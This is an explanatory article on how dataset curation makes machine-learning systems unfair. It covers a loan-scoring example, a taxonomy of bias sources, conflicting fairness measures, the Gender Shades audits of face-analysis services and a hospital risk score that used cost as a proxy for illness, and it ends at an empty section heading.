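# How datasets make machine-learning systems unfair, and why developers often find out after release

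## How a dataset can make a model unfair

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having people write them. Organisations use it to sort people and the things people produce, for example to rank loan applicants, pick out patients for extra care or match a face to a photograph. These systems can treat groups of people unequally even when their code works as its developers intended. The cause is often the dataset and the decisions people made when choosing, collecting, labelling, filtering and documenting its examples, work known as dataset curation. Developers often discover the unfairness late, and researchers disagree about how much of it comes from the data and how much from the model.

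### Learning from labelled examples

A hypothetical bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. Its records of past borrowers pair facts about each person (savings, income, occupation) with a label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which is the answer the model should learn to predict. These records are the training data. A learning algorithm uses them to produce a rule. According to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, the rule is typically a score with a threshold, so the bank lends to everyone who scores above some value. In the simplest case, the algorithm tries candidate rules and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data.

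Suppose the bank's program looks only at savings and chooses between two thresholds, €1,000 and €100. Among salaried workers, the higher threshold gives the wrong answer for 4% of people and the lower one for 16%. Farmers keep their wealth in land and machinery, so the higher threshold misjudges 50% of them and the lower one only 10%. The program adds up the errors across both groups and chooses the threshold with the smaller total.

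| Training data | Errors at €1,000 | Errors at €100 | Threshold chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 salaried workers, 50 farmers | 63 | 157 | €1,000 |
| 500 salaried workers, 500 farmers | 270 | 130 | €100 |

The code is identical in both runs. In the first run, the program learns a rule that misjudges half the farmers, yet its overall error rate is only 6.3%. A more flexible model that also received each person's occupation could learn a separate threshold for farmers, but only if the data included enough of them. The same textbook's *Introduction* makes the broader point that a program can generalise reliably only from numerous, varied and well-labelled examples, and that records of human behaviour usually contain old prejudices and inequalities.

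### Two kinds of harm

A farmer whom the bank wrongly refuses suffers a harm of allocation, in which a system unfairly withholds an opportunity or resource from members of some group. A harm of representation occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or stereotyped way, as when an image search for "farmer" returns only men. Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach drew this distinction in 2017. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) points out that software that tags pictures or processes text seldom decides who gets a loan or a job, but it can change what people believe about a group and therefore the group's standing. *The Ethics of AI in Education* (2024) adds that allocation happens in single transactions, while damage to how people see a group builds up slowly and is often an underlying cause of unfair allocation.

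Sources differ on whether poor service, such as a voice assistant that works badly for people with one accent, is a harm of allocation. *Fairness*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook, counts it as one, whereas *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate the ethics of AI systems, gives it a separate category. Harms of allocation are easier to measure than stereotyping, which mostly doesn't leave a record as a refusal does.

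### Where bias enters a dataset

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) identifies seven sources of harm and sorts them by the stage of work at which each arises. The bank can run into several of them before it trains a model.

Suppose a lender trains a system on records of past borrowers from its city branches, then uses it for customers in the countryside. Suresh and Guttag call the result representation bias, which occurs when the sample contains too little of some part of the population and the model generalises badly to those people. This can happen because the lender chose the wrong population or sampled unevenly from the right one. It can also happen when the sampling is even, because a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of the sample, which may be too few people to learn from.

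Someone then decides what to record about each borrower. The city branches log a payment as late after one day and the country branches after thirty, so city customers appear to pay late far more often than country customers with the same habits. This is measurement bias, which arises because a dataset rarely contains the thing a developer cares about, here a person's reliability. Instead it contains a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. When the proxy tracks reliability differently in different groups, the model learns the difference in record-keeping as if it were a difference between people.

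Deleting a sensitive column does not remove this kind of problem. If the bank drops ethnicity from its records, the postcode may still reveal it. *Classification* explains that even without an obvious proxy like the postcode, many features that each correlate only slightly with a person's group can together predict the group accurately. A model that would have used the missing column gets the same information from the others.

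The label needs closer scrutiny than any other column. The bank wants to know who would repay a loan, but finding out takes years, so it uses "a loan officer approved this person" as the label. The model then learns to imitate loan officers, including any biases they had against some applicants. *Introduction* singles out the label because a biased one is guaranteed to pull predictions away from what the developer meant to predict, while a flaw in another column may not affect them.

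Sometimes people are hired to label the data. Suppose the bank pays a team to mark applicants' letters as "reliable" or "unreliable", and the team, all from the capital, marks down letters written in a rural dialect. Suresh and Guttag class this as measurement bias too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends their taxonomy to nine sources and lists labelling separately. That seems sensible, because the bank can fix a wrong label by choosing another, but fixing one-sided labelling requires a more varied team and a check on whether labellers from different backgrounds agree.

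The bank then cleans the data with a script that deletes every record with a blank credit history. Most of these records belong to young people and recent immigrants. Even if the original sample was fine, the bank now has the same data as if it had never sampled the people whose records were deleted, and nobody can tell that they were removed without comparing the finished dataset with the original.

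Finally, the bank sets aside some records as a test set to measure how well the model works. These records come from the same cleaned file, so they include few country customers and hardly anyone without a credit history. The model can therefore do badly on those people with little effect on its score. Suresh and Guttag call this evaluation bias. It does the most damage in a benchmark, a public test set that many developers share, because an unrepresentative benchmark leads all of them to favour models that work for the people it contains.

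Even if a bank gets all six steps right, its data can reflect past discrimination. If earlier lenders refused loans to a group for decades, its members may own less today, and an accurate dataset will record that. This is historical bias, in which the data match the world but the model still produces harmful results. The remaining three sources in the framework concern the model and its use. Aggregation bias comes from fitting one rule to groups that need different ones, learning bias from training choices that widen gaps in performance, and deployment bias from using a system for something other than its intended purpose.

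More data, the obvious remedy, fixes some sources of unfairness but not others, so it matters which source is involved. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues at a hospital. One trains a model to detect heart attacks, sees that it misses more of them in women, and improves it by adding more records of women who had heart attacks. The other trains a model to pick lab technicians from their CVs, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model favours men, and it still does after he adds many more women to the data.

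In their notation, a sampling function, s, selects the people in the dataset from the population. Another function, t, turns what the developer wants to know about each person (such as whether they are a suitable technician) into what the dataset records (a rating). Collecting more data changes s but not t. The new records helped the heart-attack model because its problem was in s. The hiring model's problem was in t, and each additional CV came with a rating from the same biased process.

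### How an average hides a subgroup

A test set that includes every group can still hide a disparity, a difference between groups in error rate or outcome, if the developer reports only the overall error rate. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 people. The model makes 190 errors on the 9,500 people in group A, a rate of 2%, and 100 errors on the 500 people in group B, a rate of 20%. The overall error rate is 2.9%. From that figure alone, the developer can't tell that the model fails group B ten times as often as group A.

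The same arithmetic affects what developers choose to work on. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point removes 95 errors in group A but only 5 in group B. Developers trying to improve the overall figure therefore gain nineteen times as much from a one-point cut in group A's error rate. The same imbalance applies to a training algorithm that minimises total errors.

Reporting results for each subgroup is the natural way to look for disparities, but it is unreliable when subgroups are small. Suresh and Guttag describe a loan dataset of 1,000 people with 300 kept for testing. If group B makes up 5% of those 300, it has 15 members. With a true error rate of 20%, there is about a 17% chance that the test finds no more than one error among them, and the disparity goes unnoticed. If group B's true error rate were 2%, the same as group A's, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one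 error, and a single error would give a measured rate of 6.7%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues on these grounds that auditors should use statistical tests that account for the size of each group, and should accept that below some size the data cannot show whether a disparity exists.

### Three measures of fairness

So far "unfair" has meant a higher error rate, but there are several kinds of error and several things a developer might want to equalise. Let the bank's model now flag the applicants it predicts will default. A flag is a "positive" result, although it is bad news for the applicant. (*Classification* notes that this convention is a frequent source of confusion.) Three measures come up constantly:

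- Equal selection rates: the model flags the same share of each group.
- Equal false positive rates: among people who would in fact repay, the model wrongly flags the same share of each group.
- Equal precision: among the people it flags, the same share of each group would in fact default. Statisticians also call precision the positive predictive value, or PPV.

Each criterion has a strength and a weakness. Equal selection rates fit the view that all groups have an equal claim to what is being offered. But a bank could meet this criterion by flagging city applicants after careful study and country applicants at random, as long as the rates matched. Equal false positive rates focus on who is harmed by the model's mistakes, but they are calculated from the labels, so they don't help if the labels are wrong. Equal precision ensures that a flag is equally reliable for every group. The equivalent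 criterion for scores is that a given score should correspond to the same risk in every group. According to *Classification*, ordinary training often achieves this, so a developer may be able to satisfy the criterion without changing anything.

It would be convenient if a good enough model could meet all three. In general it can't.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of scores that predict reoffending, sets out an identity that ties the measures together:

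FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate (the share of actual positives that the model misses), PPV is precision, and p is the base rate (the share of the group that is actually positive). The identity follows from counting, so it holds for any yes-or-no classifier that flags at least some actual positives. The model correctly flags a fraction p(1 − FNR) of the group, and for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the false flags as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share that is actually negative, gives the false positive rate.

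In this example, the model has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, one in the city and one in the country. The base rates are 0.5 in the city and 0.2 in the country, which are unrealistically high for a bank but keep the arithmetic simple.

| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| People who would default | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
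| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| People who would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Among customers who would repay, the model is four times as likely to flag those in the city as those in the country. It is equally precise in both places and misses the same share of defaulters. The gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates of default. The model also flags 50% of all city customers and 20% of all country customers.

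The bank can close the gap in false positive rates, but it must then either miss more city defaulters or let precision differ between the city and the country. If it lowers the city's false positive rate to 5% and keeps precision at 0.8, the identity requires a false negative rate of 80% there, which means missing four out of five defaulters. If it keeps the false negative rate at 20% instead, it makes 400 correct flags and 25 wrong ones in the city. Precision rises to 94% there and stays at 80% in the country, so a flag is stronger evidence of default in the city.

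*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions for fair risk scores. A given score should mean the same risk in every group, people who have the predicted outcome should get the same average score in every group, and so should people who don't. The paper proves that scores can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in every group (equal base rates). Even meeting them approximately requires coming close to one of those two cases. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as models.

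"Unbiased" therefore means little unless the speaker specifies a measure. Two people can disagree about whether the bank's model is fair, even if both calculate correctly from the same table, because they use different measures. Statisticians also call an estimate unbiased when it is correct on average, regardless of how it affects particular groups. Choosing a measure is an ethical decision about which mistakes matter most and who should bear them, and Chouldechova states explicitly that fairness itself is not a statistical concept.

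In practice, p is the share of people with a positive label, which may differ from the share who are truly positive. If the country branches are slow to record defaults, part of the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 comes from record-keeping. The identity holds either way, so the bank can't use it to work out how large that part is.

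## Face-analysis services: who was missing from the photographs

In 2018, two researchers showed that face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. These services guess characteristics such as age or gender from a photograph of a person. Developers pay to build them into their own products, so a fault in one service can affect the users of many products.

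The work began by chance while Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, was building an art installation that used commercial software to follow people's head movements. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, the software didn't work reliably on darker-skinned users, so her team had a lighter-skinned member demonstrate it in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then ran photographs of herself through several commercial programs. Some found no face, and the rest got her gender wrong.

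### Gaps in the benchmarks

To learn whether her face was an exception, Buolamwini needed a test set with enough people who looked like her. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first checked two existing benchmarks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released IJB-A in 2015, with 500 public figures chosen for geographical diversity. Adience, from 2014, was a benchmark for guessing gender and age. One of them labelled a photograph of each person on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types from lightest (I) to darkest (VI). They called types I to III "lighter" and IV to VI "darker". Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience.

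Automatic collection is one way such gaps arise. Many large face datasets start with a face detector, a program that finds faces in pictures from the web. If the detector misses darker faces more often, fewer of them enter the dataset, and tests on that dataset won't include the faces it missed. Labeled Faces in the Wild, long the standard benchmark for face recognition, contains celebrity faces collected this way, and one estimate put it at 77.5% male and 83.5% white. IJB-A was built without face detectors to limit this bias, but it still included few darker-skinned women.

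Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB), from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. Politicians are public figures, and government websites offer their photographs under permissive licences. They chose countries with a high proportion of women in parliament: Iceland, Finland and Sweden for lighter skin, and Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa for darker skin. A dermatologist made the final decision on the skin-type labels. The gender labels were "female" and "male" because the services returned only those two labels.

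| Benchmark | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |
| PPB | 21.3% | 25.0% | 23.3% | 30.3% |

The portraits were an easy test because most people faced the camera in good light, with a neutral expression or a smile. The authors expected higher error rates on everyday photographs.

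### Error rates by skin type and gender

In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through the gender classifiers of Microsoft, IBM and Face++, which is Megvii's service. The table gives the share of each subgroup that a service assigned to the wrong gender. (The paper labels this figure "1 − PPV", but its numbers fit this simpler meaning better than the precision defined earlier.)

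| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the benchmark but accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes. For women with type VI skin, two of the services were wrong about 47% of the time, which is little better than guessing at random.

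A test set with the same mix of people as IJB-A would have hidden most of this. If each subgroup's error rate stayed the same, Microsoft's overall error rate on such a set would have been about 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM's about 5.1% instead of 12.1%. If the training data have the same gaps, as in the bank example, the model also learns least about the people the test set barely includes.

Still, the missing faces were only part of the problem. IJB-A contained about 22 darker-skinned women. At Microsoft's error rate for this group, a test on them would produce four or five mistakes on average, with only about a 4% chance of fewer than two, so anyone who had reported their results separately would probably have noticed something wrong. Doing so required skin-type labels, which one person could add to 500 photographs by hand. The companies' documentation gave no results on existing gender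 benchmarks, so outsiders can't tell what testing they did.

Photograph quality was another possible explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking only at South Africa, whose parliament had comparably sharp portraits and the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's service made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. The sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their perfect score is weak evidence by itself. The result for the roughly 150 darker-skinned women is more reliable, and it is close to the figure for the whole benchmark.

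### The second audit

The researchers sent the three companies their results in December 2017 and named the companies publicly in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, a small face-recognition firm. The next table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the subgroups with the highest and lowest error rates. In August 2018, every service had its highest error rate for darker-skinned women and its lowest for lighter-skinned men.

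| Service | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | – | 22.5 |
| Amazon | – | 31.4 |

All three original companies had released new versions by then. Their error rates fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points for darker-skinned women and by 5.7 to 8.3 points overall. No subgroup had to lose accuracy for another to gain it. Amazon's service misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, almost the same share as IBM's and Face++'s services had a year earlier.

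Public naming probably helped, but it's unclear how much. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so there is no way to know how fast they were improving. IBM had also started on its new model before it received the results. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson system, told MIT Media Lab that the company had worked on the model for eight or nine months and that it wasn't specifically a response to the paper.

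The companies may also have tuned their services to the test. The researchers kept the benchmark private, but they described it in their paper in enough detail for a company to rebuild it, as IBM did. A service tuned to these 1,270 portraits could do worse on other faces.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon rejected the findings. In *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, general manager of artificial intelligence at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, argued that the audit had tested facial analysis rather than facial recognition. Facial analysis guesses attributes such as gender, while facial recognition compares one face with others, and Wood said the two use different technology and different training data. Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* reports her reply that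 any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use a guess about gender to narrow a search. Wood was right that an error rate for guessing gender doesn't measure how well a system matches faces. This limits what can be concluded about police searches from the audit, but it doesn't change the errors the audit found in gender classification.

Wood also complained that the researchers had used a version of the service that Amazon had since improved. Buolamwini answered that some customers keep using old versions, and asked how many had switched. Amazon tested the new version on more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. Buolamwini objected that Amazon had given too little information about the dataset for anyone to judge the result. An ethnic category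 can also cover a wide range of skin types, which is why the original audit labelled skin type directly.

The hardest dispute to settle was about confidence scores. Amazon's service attaches a score to each answer, and Wood said that results meant little unless the researchers disclosed their threshold. He recommended a threshold of 99% for police use of facial recognition. The choice can greatly affect the measured error rate. In 2018, IBM counted only answers with a confidence above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the benchmark. The second audit counted every answer and found a rate of 16.97%.

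However, a service with a high threshold avoids mistakes by withholding answers, and it may withhold more of them for some groups. Buolamwini and Gebru found that the confidence scores of IBM's 2017 service were lowest for darker-skinned women. Wood reported that Amazon's matching service produced no false matches at a 99% threshold when it compared parliamentary portraits with a million other faces, but didn't say how many true matches it missed. Customers also don't necessarily follow the advice. The Washington County Sheriff's Office, which used Amazon's service, told the news site Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold, though it later added that it used the results only as leads.

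### What IBM's improvement proves

The usual explanation for the disparity is that the companies trained their models on too few photographs of darker-skinned women. Outsiders couldn't check this, because none of the companies described its training data. Public datasets offer indirect evidence. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, includes figures for seven prominent face datasets, in which the share of darker-skinned people ranged from 5.4% to 35.6%. The companies may have had better data, but Buolamwini pointed out that nobody could assume so without disclosure.

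IBM's improvement does not prove that the training data was responsible, because IBM changed more than the data. Puri said the new model had learned from half a million images "with balanced types", but he also said in the same statement that it used a different and more robust neural network. IBM's written reply, which MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* page quotes, likewise mentions "different training data and different recognition capabilities". Microsoft also expanded its training data, revised its benchmarks and improved its classifier all at once, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*. To isolate the effect of the data, IBM would have had to train its old network on the new images, or its new network on the old ones, and publish the results.

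Cameras often expose dark skin poorly, but that didn't make the errors unavoidable, since a new model cut Microsoft's gap from 20.8 points to 1.5 on the same photographs. The companies could have fixed most of the problem earlier, whatever mix of data and engineering that took.

At IBM Research, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) tried to find out which features of a face caused the errors. For *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, they rebuilt the parliamentary benchmark and tested the version of IBM's service available in August 2018, which was 82.5% accurate on darker-skinned women. They digitally lightened the skin in photographs of 212 of these women and changed nothing else in the pictures. If skin colour itself caused the errors, lightening it should have corrected most of the service's more than thirty mistakes. One method corrected five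 and a more realistic one corrected nine. The researchers call the effect of skin type minimal. "Small" might be fairer, since nine is about a quarter of the mistakes, but most of the mistakes clearly had another cause.

Hair seemed a likely cause, since 29 of 33 misclassified darker-skinned women had short hair. Muthukumar and colleagues trained other classifiers on photographs cropped to exclude hair, and the gap remained. One was 82.5% accurate on darker-skinned women and 97.6% on lighter-skinned women. Hair may still have influenced IBM's service, which used a different model, but a model can evidently produce the disparity without it.

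The group also trained a classifier on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs, and looked for the smallest set of features that would make it classify a face as female. Lips, eyes and cheeks stood out, often with make-up. Although CelebA is 58.1% female, according to the figures in Buolamwini's testimony, the classifier was 97.5% accurate on lighter-skinned men, 86.8% on lighter-skinned women and only 70.5% on darker-skinned women. The women in the dataset were celebrities who wore more make-up than most women do, a problem that an audit would have missed if it only counted men and women.

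This fits Buolamwini and Gebru's earlier suggestion that darker skin may go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. Gaps in the data could therefore still explain the errors, but Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that training sets need variety in profession, culture and economic status as well as ethnicity, which is much harder to collect than equal numbers by skin type.

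More recent work on face matching also suggests that balancing the training data helps but has limits. *SynthFaces* (2026) compares models using a ratio of error rates between racial groups, where 1 means equal rates. A model trained on computer-generated faces balanced by demographic group averaged 1.10, while a model trained on another synthetic dataset averaged 1.53. The model trained on the balanced set was less accurate overall. The two datasets differ in more than their balance, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance either.

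Broadening a dataset can also lead developers to use people's photographs without their consent. IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on the website Flickr of people who had never agreed to help train face recognition. Later projects such as FHIBE, an image set made with its subjects' consent, try to avoid this.

### Face matching since 2019

By 2023, IBM had stopped making face-analysis software and Microsoft had announced that it would retire its gender classifier, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. Face matching is still widely used, and NIST tests it regularly. In a false positive, the software matches photographs of two different people, which can let a stranger through a gate or make an innocent person a suspect. In a false negative, it fails to match two photographs of the same person, who may then be unable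 to unlock a phone or pass a border check.

In December 2019, NIST reported that most of the 189 face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently across demographic groups. In one-to-one matching, false positive rates for Asian and African American faces were 10 to 100 times as high as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. African American women often had the highest rates. Wood's distinction between analysis and recognition therefore gave little reassurance about recognition in general, although the size and cause of the disparities could differ between the two tasks.

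NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes the two kinds of error to different causes. False negatives depend heavily on image quality. A camera may underexpose dark skin, overexpose fair skin or catch very tall and very short people at a bad angle. Better lighting could fix some of that without retraining. False positives differ between groups even in excellent photographs. An algorithm gives each pair of faces a similarity score and applies the same threshold to everyone. If it tends to give higher scores to pairs of different people from one group, more of those pairs cross the threshold. NIST says that having too few members of a group in the training data can cause these higher scores.

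These differences matter more in large searches. NIST sets the threshold in its false positive test so that an algorithm wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs overall. Suppose one group's rate is ten times as high, and a system compares the face of someone from that group with 100,000 photographs of other people from the group, one at a time. The search would return 30 false matches on average, instead of 3. Some search algorithms work differently, so NIST measures their disparities separately.

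How equal face matching is today depends on the algorithm, so a buyer needs the figures for the particular one on offer. NIST's summary table, last updated in March 2025, lists algorithms individually and compares each one's best and worst false positive rates across five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes. In the related task of guessing age from a face, disparities were shrinking among the newest algorithms in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, but that isn't evidence about matching.

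Face matching has become more accurate overall. NIST presents one developer's results, those of Rank One Computing from 2017 to 2026, as an example of broad and lasting gains. In the same presentation, NIST warns of the risk from organisations that keep using old algorithms. Buolamwini had the same concern when Amazon dismissed the audit for testing an outdated version.

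## A hospital risk score: predicting cost in place of illness

US hospitals used a risk score to choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developers had trained the model to predict each patient's cost as a proxy for how much care the patient would need. This fault was in the label, so adding patients would not have removed it. More varied data can help when the gap is in the sample, as when a model has seen too few photographs of darker-skinned women.

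The researchers did not name the company that made the score. In a statement for a US Senate hearing, Senator Ron Wyden (2024) identified the company as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

### How patients entered the programme

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complex illnesses. They give patients dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to decide who gets a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

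Ideally, the places would go to the patients who would benefit most, but finding them means estimating how each person would fare with and without the programme. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, so the software only has to predict need.

At the hospital in the study, the score ranked all patients once a year. Those above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For anyone else above the 55th percentile, the system sent the patient's primary care doctor background information and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

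The model calculated the score from the previous year's insurance claims, which list a patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. The developers had deliberately left out race. The label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year.

### Why the developers chose cost

A model can only learn to predict something that is in the data. In his written testimony to the Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) points out that no insurer has a column for "future health needs". Insurers do have data on cost, and they measure it well. Cost also seemed a sensible stand-in for health needs, since sick people generally need more care and care costs money. The programmes exist partly to save money, so it was also reasonable to look for patients with high future costs.

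The whole industry predicted cost, and non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar models. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used scores in 2016, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. A developer who switched to another label would probably have looked worse in that comparison.

### How an accurate forecast understated need

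Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic condition on its white patients and $1,600 on its Black patients. A model that forecasts cost perfectly will give the same score to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five, because each will cost $8,000. If the programme takes everyone with a forecast above $7,000, it will accept the white patient but reject a Black patient who also has four conditions, because that patient's forecast is only $6,400.

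The real spending gap had the same effect. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients. The gap was still $1,144 when Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific conditions.

The model could reproduce this gap without data on race, because its inputs recorded the care patients had received. A patient who saw fewer specialists last year has fewer procedures and lower costs in the claims, and will probably cost less next year too. The model learns that pattern and gives the patient a lower score.

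Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference in spending. The researchers suggest that poverty is one cause, because Black patients are more likely to be poor, and poverty makes it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work. They also suggest that race can affect care directly, through discrimination, distrust of doctors or poor communication. In a trial by Alsan, Garrick and Graziani in Oakland, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

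Black patients also had fewer specialist visits and hospital operations, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* notes that some spending went to emergencies caused by diabetes or high blood pressure, so patients with the same spending could have different levels of need.

### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues had data from 2013 to 2015 on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

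A count of conditions doesn't measure their severity, so the researchers also looked at test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier research, a difference of that size implies a 30% difference in the risk of death. The researchers also tested whether the programme had distorted these comparisons by making enrolled patients healthier, and ruled out a large effect.

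The researchers then simulated a correction. They compared a white patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the threshold were equally healthy. The swaps raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

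The second figure comes from a simulation rather than a better model. The simulation used patients' actual health during the year, which no forecast can know in advance. It also swapped patients in only one direction, so it never replaced a healthier Black patient with a sicker white one. A model that the researchers trained to predict illness produced a much smaller increase.

### Which checks the score would have passed

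Take the requirement that a given score should mean the same thing in every group. In symbols:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

R is the score, Y is an outcome, and E is the average of Y among patients with that score. The result of the audit depends on which outcome the auditor chooses for Y.

If Y is cost, the score passes. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who compared forecasts with actual costs by race would have found only these gaps of 3% to 4%, which are far too small to show how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with similar scores.

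At the risk score that triggers automatic selection, Black patients have an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. A score that predicts cost will produce such a gap as long as Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, because Black patients will then be sicker than White patients with the same costs. Making the cost forecast more accurate therefore doesn't fix the problem.

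A comparison of selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the automatically selected group. The score therefore selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients in a given year, so it appears to favour Black patients. But Black patients were also much sicker. They had an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, 58% more than the white average of 1.2, while their costs were only 12% higher.

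More patients would not have fixed the score, because each new patient would also have been labeled with a cost. The hiring model in Suresh and Guttag's example had the same problem with its label. Using local patients didn't help either. When the researchers trained their own cost model on this hospital's data, only 14.1% of the patients it ranked highest were Black. Adding race as an input would have changed little, since the forecasts already matched costs in both groups.

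### Three labels compared

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models that differed only in what they predicted, to see how much the choice of label mattered. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. None received race as an input. The researchers trained the models on two-thirds of the patients and tested them on the rest.

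The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. The middle columns give these patients' share of all costs and illness in the test data.

| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

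Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group the model selected. The researchers describe the models' performance as otherwise similar. This slightly overstates the similarity, because the illness model's group accounted for about a quarter less of total spending than the cost model's group did, a difference that would matter to an insurer.

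Total spending is a poor target, though, even for an insurer or health system that cares only about money. According to the paper, care programmes work mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The illness model did almost as well as the total-cost model on avoidable costs (18.2% against 18.7%), and the model trained on avoidable costs did better than both.

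The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for a patient's needs. A patient with five stable conditions may gain less from a nurse's attention than one with two uncontrolled ones. A condition also counts only if it has been diagnosed, and Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. If some of their illnesses went unrecorded, a model trained on diagnoses would still understate their needs, though probably by less than one trained on cost.

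### How much doctors corrected

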